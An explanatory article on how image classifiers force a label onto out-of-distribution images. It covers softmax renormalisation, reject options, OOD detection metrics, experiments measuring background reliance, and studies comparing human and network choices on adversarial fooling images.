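# Forced-choice labelling and reject options in image classifiers given out-of-distribution images

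## What a classifier does with an image that contains none of its classes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "horse" or "boat". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train the network on a large set of labelled photographs, the training set, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones that people gave. A standard classifier cannot decline to label an image, so it returns a label from its list whatever the image shows, which is called a forced choice.

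An in-distribution image contains one of the classifier's classes and comes from the same source as the training photographs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image contains none of the classes. Some researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for images of known classes in an unfamiliar style, such as cartoons of cats. Those images pose a different problem because the list of classes still includes a correct label for them.

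Warden's *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* describes examples of forced choice outside the laboratory. A phone app recognised plant diseases on leaves well but labelled a computer keyboard a damaged crop. An early network, trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled a plate "toilet seat" because the list had no plates and a toilet was the closest white circular object on it. When people pointed the same network at their own faces, it returned "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". The list had no label for people, but most of the training photographs of masks and seat belts had a face in them. The face was a background cue, meaning something outside the labelled object that tends to appear with it, as grass does with cows.

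### The softmax formula

For each image a classifier with K classes first computes K numbers, one per class, which engineers call logits. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class relative to the others. The softmax formula then turns the logits a₁, a₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

Each softmax output is a positive term divided by the sum of the terms for all K known classes, so the outputs always add up to one, whether the image shows a cow, a keyboard or television static. The classifier returns the class with the largest output, and that output is its softmax confidence.

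Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5.7 for cow, 3.9 for horse and 0 for boat have exponentials of about 299, 49 and 1, which gives cow a probability of roughly 0.86. Lowering all three logits by 5 shrinks each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so cow still gets 0.86. If a strange image weakened the evidence for every class equally, the probabilities would not change. As early as 2014, *Towards Open World Recognition* warned that normalisation keeps softmax probabilities from decaying as images move away from the known data.

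Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that softmax rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes, even for images that resemble none of them, because its exponential magnifies differences between logits. A gap of 3 between two logits makes one class about twenty times as probable as the other.

### How the probability of "none" disappears

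Every photograph in the training set contains one of the classes. The network therefore learns how often each label goes with a given kind of picture among pictures that have a label. For an ideally trained classifier the output is a conditional probability:

P(class k | image, some known class is present) = P(class k | image) / P(some known class is present | image)

The denominator on the right equals one minus the probability of "none". *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the quotient above from the distribution of all images the classifier will receive in use, with or without a known class. Removing the images without a known class gives the training distribution and multiplies the probability of every remaining pair of image and label by the same constant. Summing over the known labels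 gives the probability of the image in the training distribution, which includes the same constant. Dividing the probability of the pair by the probability of the image cancels the constant and leaves the quotient.

The derivation assumes that cows, horses and boats look the same in use as in training and appear in the same proportions. If the proportions differ, that also makes the outputs inaccurate. Warden's example is an animal classifier that was trained to recognize penguins and is then used in the Amazon, where any image it labels as a penguin is presumably mislabelled.

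An empty pasture shows the size of the effect. Suppose the photograph shows grass, a fence and no clearly visible animal. A cow might still be lying behind the hedge, so its probability is small without being zero. The numbers here are invented:

| Label | True probability given the image | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| cow | 0.03 | 0.855 |
| horse | 0.005 | 0.142 |
| boat | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
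| none of these | 0.9649 | no output exists |

The three known classes together have a probability of 0.0351. Dividing each class's probability by 0.0351 gives the right-hand column, and the classifier labels the pasture "cow" with a confidence of about 0.85. That figure is correct if the picture is known to contain one of the three, in which case a cow is six times as likely as a horse. But it greatly overstates the chance that the picture contains a cow, which is 3%. The missing row can't be recovered from the output, because the right-hand column would be the same if the true probabilities of cow, horse and boat were all a hundred times smaller, or if the image were a blurred photograph that certainly showed one of the three.

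*Generalized ODIN* (2020) attributes the overconfidence of classifiers to this quotient and to the closed-world assumption behind it, that every image belongs to a known class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that for outliers the numerator and denominator are both small, but their quotient can still be large.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so a direct test needs artificial data. Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, drew points in a plane from four overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each cloud standing for a class. They trained a small network on three of the clouds and left out the fourth, which lay in among the others. Because they had built the data themselves, they could calculate both the plain probability of each class and the probability given that the point belonged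 to a known class. They then checked which of the two the softmax outputs matched:

| Share of the left-out class in all data | Mean squared error, plain probability | Mean squared error, conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| 70% | 0.0748 | 0.0017 |
| 94% | 0.1876 | 0.0008 |

The usual reading of a softmax output as "the probability that this is a cow" is therefore nearly harmless when unknown things are rare but fails when they are common. All the test points came from the three known clouds, though, so the experiment supports the formula only where the network had training data. Far from that data, the formula gives little guidance because its numerator and denominator both approach zero, and the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

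### Kinds of out-of-distribution image

The renormalisation argument fits best when an OOD image shows a background without its object, like the pasture. Such an image has much in common with the training photographs, and its background determines which known class scores highest. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, call images spurious OOD if they have the background cue of a known class but lack the object. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land, then tested them on scenes of water and land from a separate collection. The networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird".

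An image may instead show an unknown object, such as Warden's keyboard. If the object appears against a familiar background (a boat on a lake, for the bird classifier), the image also counts as spurious OOD. Researchers call the image near OOD if the unknown object resembles the known classes and far OOD if it does not, but how similar objects look to people does not reliably predict what the network will do. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to separate trucks from cars. It learns whatever features separate those two. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may label it a truck with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn how dogs differ from vehicles.

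Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its softmax confidence averaged 91%. The training set contained nothing like the noise, and the confidence comes from extrapolation and from the exponential in the softmax formula. It would be odd to interpret it as the probability that the noise is a particular digit, given that it is a digit.

### Two reasons to decline

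A reject option, or abstention, lets a classifier decline to name any of its classes. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) define it as an extra symbol in the label set and trace the study of such models to 1970. They distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for images whose correct label is on the list but hard to determine, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple to tell them apart. Novelty rejection is for images too unlike anything in the training set.

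A classifier can be less confident about an image that contains one of its classes than about an image that contains none. If a large animal in fog is certainly either a cow or a horse, with equal chances, the classifier's confidence is 0.5, compared with 0.85 for the empty pasture. A rule that rejects everything below 0.7 would reject the animal and accept the pasture. Li and colleagues describe the general mistake as confusing uncertainty about which known label is right with uncertainty about whether any of them is. They found that ImageNet photographs with several listed objects in them produced markedly less certain outputs than other ImageNet photographs, although they came from the distribution on which the networks had trained.

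*Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that either assigns meat one of four freshness grades or outputs "No Result". The paper classes scenes without meat as OOD. It classes images with glare, reflections from plastic film or borderline freshness as hard in-distribution cases, because they still show meat and one of the four grades is correct. The classifier uses a single confidence threshold for both kinds of image.

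### Scores, thresholds and measures

A selective classifier is a classifier with a rule for when to reject an image. The rule normally computes a rejection score for each image and rejects the image if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the selective classifier returns the classifier's label. The simplest score is one minus the softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as the baseline for later methods to improve on, but Narasimhan and colleagues prove that it can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Many papers reverse the sign of the score, so that a high score marks an image as in-distribution.

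*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) sets out the basic measures and derives the best possible rule from the losses assigned to different errors. Coverage is the share of in-distribution images that the selective classifier accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on those accepted images, which equals their error rate if a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0. For example, if the classifier accepts 900 of 1,000 in-distribution photographs of cows, horses and boats and mislabels 45 of those 900, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 5%. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

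To measure how well a system detects out-of-distribution (OOD) images, researchers treat "in-distribution" as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the system accepts. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD image as more suspect than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank in-distribution images as more suspect than OOD images.

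A small example shows how to calculate FPR95 and AUROC. Nineteen of twenty in-distribution images have rejection scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.19, and the twentieth scores 0.60. Five OOD images score 0.145 (the empty pasture), 0.175, 0.185, 0.62 and 0.65. To accept 95% of the in-distribution images, or nineteen of them, the threshold must be 0.19. Three of the five OOD images score below it, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is based on comparing every OOD image with every in-distribution image, which makes 100 pairs. The pasture outscores 14 of the twenty in-distribution images, the next two OOD images outscore 17 and 18, and the last two outscore all twenty. The OOD image scores higher in 89 pairs, so AUROC is 0.89.

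A score can have a respectable AUROC even when the chosen threshold lets most OOD images through. Across fourteen networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores computed from the logits, including softmax confidence. A score can also rank images well when its raw values look absurd. The digit classifier gave the noise 91% confidence, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits mostly received even higher confidence.

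Some papers apply the 95% figure to the OOD images instead. *Open Horizons* (2025) sets the threshold so that the system rejects 95% of OOD images, then measures the share of in-distribution images it still accepts. Two convolutional networks accepted fewer than 16% of them. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, accepted between 48% and 62%, depending on the score used. In the example above, rejecting all five OOD images would require a threshold just under 0.145 and would keep 14 of the 20 in-distribution images.

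Some researchers combine both kinds of error into one number. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) still measure coverage as a share of in-distribution images, but they count every accepted OOD image as an error when calculating selective risk. If the system that accepted 900 photographs and mislabelled 45 also accepts 100 empty pastures, its selective risk rises from 5% to 14.5%. The result depends heavily on how many pastures the tester includes.

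## Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background

A classifier that labels an empty pasture "cow" has learned to associate grass with cows, but this error doesn't show how much the grass affects the label when a cow is present. To measure that, researchers separate objects from their backgrounds, test the classifier on each part alone, and then test it on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs.

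### Taking photographs apart

Researchers first mark where the object is. A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around the object, which is easy to draw but includes some background at the corners. A mask marks the object pixel by pixel. Researchers can use either to make background-only images, in which something else covers or replaces the object, and object-only images, in which a plain colour or noise replaces the scene. A composite combines the object from one photograph with the background of another.

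Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, set the pattern for later tests with a collection called ImageNet-9. They grouped 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each. They then made seven edited versions of the collection:

| Version | Object | Background |
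|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | covered by a black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered by a rectangle of tiled background | unchanged |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from an image of the next class on the list |

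Accuracy on background-only images is hard to interpret without comparing it to random guessing, which is right 11.1% of the time with nine equally common classes and 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

Researchers use background-only images in two ways. Some train a new network on them, which measures how much information backgrounds contain about the labels. Others use them only to test a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, which measures how much of that information the classifier learned when the objects were also visible. The two results can differ a lot.

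### What the edits give away

Deleting an object's pixels does not remove all information about the object. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the example of a task in which the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". If the object is blacked out, the position of the black patch still reveals the class. With animals, the outline of the patch can also reveal the class, because a black shape with four legs and a very long neck is recognizable as a giraffe.

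ImageNet-9 shows roughly how large this leak is. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects with random backgrounds, so the backgrounds carried no information about the label. Without a leak, this network should have scored at chance on background-only images. It scored about 15% when a rectangle covered the object and 26.7% when the black area followed the object's outline. Another network, trained on objects against black, scored about 23% even with rectangles, because the size of the rectangle indicates the size of the object.

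In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured the same leak in a different task, matching photographs of the same individual jaguar. A jaguar's coat pattern identifies it. They divided each model's matching score on background-only images by its score on cut-out jaguars. Averaged over 102 models, the ratio was 0.50 when a black jaguar-shaped hole remained and 0.40 when they filled the hole with computer-generated vegetation. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. So silhouettes exaggerate how much models rely on the background, but they may be good enough for comparing models.

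The filling also causes problems. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that black and grey patches are unlike anything in ordinary training photographs, so a network may respond to the patches themselves. Scattering black squares over a photograph makes some networks more likely to label it a maze or a crossword.

Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid this by tiling. They took the largest strip of the photograph outside the bounding box, repeated it until it covered a whole image, and filled the box from the result. Tiling leaves no black patch and no outline of the object, though a network may still be able to detect the rectangle.

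Inpainting looks more natural because a generative model fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the scene, but that model has learned associations of its own. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if someone removes a dog's snout, the model may paint it back in, because a snout is the most likely thing to be there. Xiao and colleagues decided against inpainting for a similar reason: a model might learn that the best way to fill a gap in a flower is with an insect. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) tries to make inpainting models less prone to invent content and less sensitive to the shape of the hole by enlarging the masks or replacing them with rectangles.

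Object-only images have the opposite problem, because a blank background can still affect the network's output. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested ten networks on finding other pictures of the same kind of object. When grey covered everything except the object, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their accuracy on full images. In the failed searches, the network's internal description of the object had shifted towards those of objects that usually appear against plain backgrounds. A third of the changed matches were kites, which people mostly photograph against the sky. On average, the networks kept 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. The networks ranked similarly when a trained classifier replaced the search task.

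Cropping avoids the need to edit images. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) describes tests on eight collections of farm photographs, using patches that were mostly background. Average accuracy fell from 92.2% on whole images to 91.1% on patches for the WeedCrop collection, and from 93.4% to 70.2% for OpenSprayer. However, a patch can still include a leaf of the labelled plant, so these figures may overstate how well the networks can classify from the background alone.

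Every method of removing the object from an image either leaves traces of it or adds something new, so researchers usually compare two sets of images edited in the same way. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain cut-out objects with rough edges and perhaps a few pixels of their old surroundings. They differ only in whether the new background comes from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the difference in accuracy between the two sets, the BG-gap, as their main measure of reliance on backgrounds.

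### What ImageNet-9 showed

Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone reached 40 to 50% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 11% for guessing. They had never seen a complete object in training, apart from any that the bounding boxes missed. The choice of edit made little difference on ordinary photographs but a large one on edited test images:

| Training images | Accuracy on test images with the same edit | Accuracy on unedited photographs |
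|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle over the object | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Tiled rectangle over the object | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Black silhouette of the object | 70.9% | 48.9% |

The network trained on silhouettes scored about 20 points higher than the one trained on tiled images when each was tested on its own type of image, but it had no lead on unedited photographs. Presumably it had learned to recognise black outlines, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

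These results concern the information in backgrounds. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers, trained on whole photographs, scored 12 to 21% on the tiled images. The 11% chance rate for nine groups may be too high a baseline for them, because they choose from 1,000 labels, 630 of which lie outside the groups. If answers outside the groups count as wrong, a classifier picking labels at random would choose the right group only about 4% of the time.

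The BG-gap for the ImageNet classifiers was 6 to 14 points. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, got 96.2% right on the original photographs, 82.3% with a background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one. The 6-point difference between the last two figures is the effect of the mismatched background. The other 14 points were lost even when the new background matched the object, so they reflect the cutting and pasting, or the loss of the particular scene the object came from. Without the same-class control, the whole 20-point drop would appear to come from the mismatch.

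The same architecture relied on backgrounds much more when Xiao and colleagues trained it on only the nine broad classes. Its BG-gap was then 14 points, and it scored 43.6% on tiled backgrounds instead of 17.8%. In a direct test, finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, even though telling 116 kinds of dog apart requires attention to the dog and telling dogs from fish does not. More training images hardly changed the gap. Xiao and colleagues did not explain the difference between the two models.

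They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the collection made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of non-insect objects "insect". These worst-case figures are weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead a network in practice. In unedited photographs, the background misled the network in about 3% of cases.

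The network seemed to rely on the background for a much larger share of photographs, about 35%. It labelled these correctly when whole but failed on the same object with a random background. The comparison doesn't control for the effects of editing, so 35% is probably too high.

### Why more accurate networks use backgrounds more and depend on them less

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were better at using the background but depended on it less. When the researchers covered the object with a white patch, ResNet-18, one of the weaker networks, still named the object's class for 0.89% of images. This figure rose with the network's accuracy, reaching 5.88% for the strongest, a very large ResNeXt. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced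 the background with white or a texture. Xiao and colleagues found the same two trends on ImageNet-9.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Training rewards a network for using anything that helps predict the label, and the usual procedure includes nothing to stop it from using the background. A more capable network therefore extracts more information from both the grass and the cow. Removing the object reveals only the improvement on backgrounds, while the result with the object present depends on which of the two signals is stronger.

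As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the object and the background each add to the logits. In a weak network, a cow adds 2 to the logit for "cow" and open water adds 2.5 to the logit for "boat", so the network labels a cow standing in the sea as a boat. In a stronger network, the cow adds 7 and the water adds 3.5. The stronger network labels the same image correctly by a wide margin, but it is also more confident than the weak network in labelling an empty sea as a boat.

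Part of the rise in background-only accuracy may come from objects left in the images. Sehwag and colleagues note that ImageNet's bounding boxes miss some objects, such as the second and third ant in a photograph of several ants. They compared all networks on the same images to allow for this, but that does not entirely solve the problem, because a stronger network is also better at spotting a leftover ant.

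The other trend, towards withstanding a changed background, has continued in newer networks, with exceptions. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) pasted ImageNet objects onto photographs of real scenes and tested 13 networks. The accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest and weakest, fell from 58.1% to 32.7%. That of ConvNeXt L, the strongest, fell from 84.8% to 75.3%, and when they kept only the classes with the cleanest cutouts, it fell by 4.9 points instead of 9.5. But ViT L, with 81.8% on unedited images, lost 18 points, more than the older and less accurate VGG 19 lost.

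Averages also hide large differences between classes. Across the 13 networks, accuracy on seat belts dropped from 85.1% to 10.5%, and on basketballs from 96.4% to 21.9%. Without the car and the wearer, a seat belt looks like a strip of fabric. Piekarek and Szyc also rated the seat-belt cutouts as poor quality, so bad edges probably contributed. Accuracy on hooks rose from 35.9% to 44.7%, so some objects are apparently easier to recognise without the clutter around them.

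### ImageNet-OOC1k

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) report the most recent large test in *How Far Is Too Far?*. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, contains 1,137 scenes from ImageNet's validation photographs with the object removed by inpainting. Automatic inpainting had often left duplicated textures or remains of the object, so they chose each region by hand, redid failed attempts and kept only scenes that passed a visual check. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, CLIP and vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of patches.

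On the empty scenes, six representative models named the removed object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. The best of all 35 models had the removed class in their top five labels for about 40% of scenes. These figures are well above those of Sehwag and colleagues, who also used ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks and images differ, so the cause is hard to identify, but a white rectangle hides more of the scene than careful inpainting does and adds a conspicuous feature.

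The wrong answers were not random either. To measure how far off they were, Bersch and colleagues defined a distance between classes. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, which it uses to compute that class's logit. Two classes with similar weights respond to similar features. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights for classes i and j, the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

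Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Of the wrong answers on empty scenes, 25.5% were among the 25 classes nearest to that of the removed object. When they shuffled the true labels among the scenes, the share was 2.9%. A scene therefore narrows down the candidates even when it doesn't identify the exact class. The measure itself may explain some of this, since two kinds of fish could have similar weights partly because both appear in water.

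Objects still mattered far more than scenes. Accuracy on cut-out objects against black, white or noise was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The three backgrounds gave similar results, which makes it less likely that one colour caused the loss. Damage from the cutting may still account for some of it, and all three backgrounds replace the object's natural surroundings.

Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the scenes, making 953,862 composites. For each scene, they ranked the pasted objects by their distance from the original object. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest 25 classes than for the nearest 25, depending on the model, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

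The objects differ as well as the distances, so some of the decline could come from awkward cutouts or unlucky placement. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for position, size, and the average difficulty of each scene and cutout, about 10 points of the 14.5-point decline remained. They also adjusted for visible edges around the objects in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, which made almost no difference.

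The steady decline depends on how one defines distance. With distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. The scene also matters, as accuracy tended to rise with distance for 76 of the 260 scenes. Accuracy mostly fell with distance for natural landscapes and more often rose for rooms, streets and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that landscapes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they did not test this.

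### Objects that the network finds and then loses

When the background causes a network to misclassify an object, the network may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected it but given more weight to the scene. Bersch and colleagues investigated this in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by applying its final classification layer to each of the 196 patches separately, which shows the class that each patch supports. They called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches supported the pasted object's class but the network gave a different answer.

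Found-but-lost cases made up 14.1% of the 75,000 composites examined, or about a third of all the errors. The right class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, and typically second. By the end of the network, support for the object had spread to about 142 patches in clear successes, but only around 54 in the found-but-lost cases.

Bersch and colleagues also tested whether the lost answers could be recovered. They swapped the model's first and second choices when the two had similar scores, the second choice had more tightly clustered patches, and the two classes were not closely related. This corrected 4,277 of the found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but they had chosen the rule's settings on the same images, which inflates the gain. With the same settings, the rule raised the accuracy of four other transformers by 0.9 to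 1.9 points.

So in these errors, the network contained evidence for the object, but that evidence did not determine the answer. The experiment does not establish why, and it covers only transformers. Most of the remaining errors were the simpler kind, in which no patch showed more than a little sign of the object.

### What a "correct" answer says about an empty scene

Background-only tests mark an answer as correct if it matches the photograph's original label. If someone edits a pelican out of a beach photograph and the classifier answers "pelican", it scores a point. Every answer marked correct in this way names an object that is no longer in the picture, and a classifier with a reject option should have declined to answer.

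The 13.3% on ImageNet-OOC1k probably understates the rate of false answers. The models had to label every scene, and most of the other 86.7% of answers presumably also named something that was not there. A few of the answers scored as wrong were true, because ImageNet has some classes for places. Bersch and colleagues found models answering "seashore" for coasts and "valley" for mountains. "Seashore" is scored as wrong for the empty beach because the expected answer is "pelican".

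*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) instead counts it as an error when a classifier names the missing object. It uses photographs that contain a typical companion of an ImageNet class but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. Four different classifiers labelled the example photographs with the missing object's class. The photographs are unedited, so masks or inpainting did not cause these errors. They were chosen to demonstrate the problem, however, so they don't show how common it is.

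## Comparing the classifier with people who must also choose a label

A person who sees a photograph of an empty pasture can say that there is no animal in it, but a standard classifier has to name one. If the classifier returns "cow", its different answer doesn't by itself show that the two process the picture differently, because only the person could decline to name an animal.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, relates this to psychology's old distinction between competence, which is what a creature or system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they know more than their handling of toys suggests. Firestone argues that a fixed list of labels may similarly prevent a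 classifier from showing what it knows. In one of Firestone's examples, a network labels a pattern of black, white and grey bars "crossword puzzle". A person would describe the bars, but the network has no output for "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* raises a related worry, that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

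The comparison is fairer if people must choose from the same list of labels as the network. If they pick the network's label, the forced choice may explain much of its odd answer. If they pick something else, the list can't be the whole explanation.

### Eight experiments with adversarial images

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tried this with adversarial images, which researchers design to make a network give a wrong label. Five of their eight experiments used fooling images, which are patterns that show no real object but a network labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published these patterns in 2015 and described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Fooling images are OOD, but unlike the pasture they have no familiar background.

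In Experiment 1, about 200 people each saw 48 fooling images with two labels under each. One was the label from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the other was picked at random from the labels of the remaining 47 images. Participants were told that a machine had labelled the picture and were asked to guess its answer. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

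A random alternative can be easy to rule out. For example, people can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob by colour alone. In Experiment 2, Zhou and Firestone therefore offered AlexNet's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". In Experiment 3a, they offered all 48 labels at once. In Experiment 3b, which comes closest to the classifier's own task, they kept the 48 labels but no longer mentioned a machine, and asked people which label they would pick if they had to pick one.

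Experiment 4 reversed the task. People saw eight patterns resembling television static, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the pattern that matched best.

The other three experiments used altered pictures of real things, so they are less relevant to images that contain none of the classes. In Experiment 5, people saw altered digits and had to choose a digit other than the original. Experiment 6 used photographs with a small disturbed patch in one corner, and Experiment 7 used computer-generated objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill".

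Zhou and Firestone gave the average rate of agreement only for Experiment 1. For all eight, they reported how many people, and how many images, had above-chance agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the public data to calculate the averages, which are in the last column with the rate for guessing in brackets:

| Experiment | Images | Options | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement |
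|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 fooling patterns | network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% (50%) |
| 2 | the same 48 | network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% (50%) |
| 3a | the same 48 | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% | 10.1% (2.1%) |
| 3b | the same 48 | 48 labels, pick your own | 90% | 81% | 10.0% (2.1%) |
| 4 | 8 static patterns | which of the 8 fits a label | 81% | 100% | 29.0% (12.5%) |
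| 5 | 100 altered digits | the nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% (11.1%) |
| 6 | 22 photographs with an altered patch | network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73.5% (50%) |
| 7 | 106 altered 3D objects | network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 59.6% (50%) |

### How agreement can be both 90% and 10%

When people chose from 48 labels, about 90% of them agreed with the network at above-chance rates, but the average person agreed with it on only 10% of the images, or just under five of the 48. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one image on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted people with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the network on half of the images.

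The binomial formula shows how low this bar is. If a person has the same probability p of matching the network on each image, independently of the others, the probability of exactly m matches is

P(m) = C(48, m) pᵐ (1 − p)⁴⁸⁻ᵐ

where C(48, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 48. A blindfolded person has p = 1/48, which gives a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% gives about 45%, so, as Dujmović and colleagues point out, nearly half of a blindfolded group would count as agreeing with the network. If p were 10% for everyone, the same calculation would give about 98%. A weak tendency that nearly everyone shares is enough to produce a figure of 90%.

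Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal that published it, and defended the count of people with an analogy. If 95% of the people who try a diet lose some weight, it is wrong to say that the diet is totally ineffective, however little they lost. Firestone argued that the experiments likewise refuted the claim that fooling images are totally unrecognizable. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that it is possible to produce such images. They added that Zhou and Firestone had written of "surprisingly universal agreement", which a reader could easily take to mean that people and the network usually gave the same answer.

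Nobody disputes the averages, and the disagreement is partly about which experiment matters most. Firestone described the 48-label task as deliberately taxing and noted that people often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read the whole list. Dujmović and colleagues focused on that task because AlexNet chooses from 1,000 labels, so a two-label test is much less like what AlexNet does.

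The averages are more useful for judging whether forced choice explains a network's strange labels, and they suggest that it explains some of them. People given 48 options chose the network's label about five times as often as they would have by guessing, but they chose a different label nine times out of ten.

The agreement also varied widely between images. One fooling image looked so much like a chain-link fence that most people chose that label. In Experiment 3b, agreement was not reliably better than guessing for 21 of the 48 images, and the most popular human answer differed from the network's for 79% of the 48. Still, Zhou and Firestone found that in Experiment 3a the network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of images, compared with 10% by chance.

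### Changing the labels and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses, using a colour or a curve to rule out most of the labels. If so, agreement with the network should fall when the wrong labels also fit the picture. They took ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw the network's label with three random ones. Another 100 saw it with three labels that the researchers had picked for objects sharing some visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 49.8% with the random alternatives and 28.5% with the picked ones. Random guessing would give 25%.

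Firestone objected that the researchers had used their own judgement as humans to find labels that would appeal to other humans, so we should expect agreement to fall. Dujmović and colleagues accepted this risk and did not claim that agreement would fall to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. The objection does not refute their narrower point that the images gave people enough information to exclude unsuitable labels, but not enough to single out one class.

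Zhou and Firestone contrast this with the network, which gave its label a confidence above 99% with all 1,000 labels available. The contrast is less striking because softmax magnifies differences between logits. They note that a group of people could also appear highly confident if each person's answer were counted as a vote and the totals were put through a similar formula. But softmax doesn't change which label ranks first, and with 48 labels the people's first choice usually differed from the network's.

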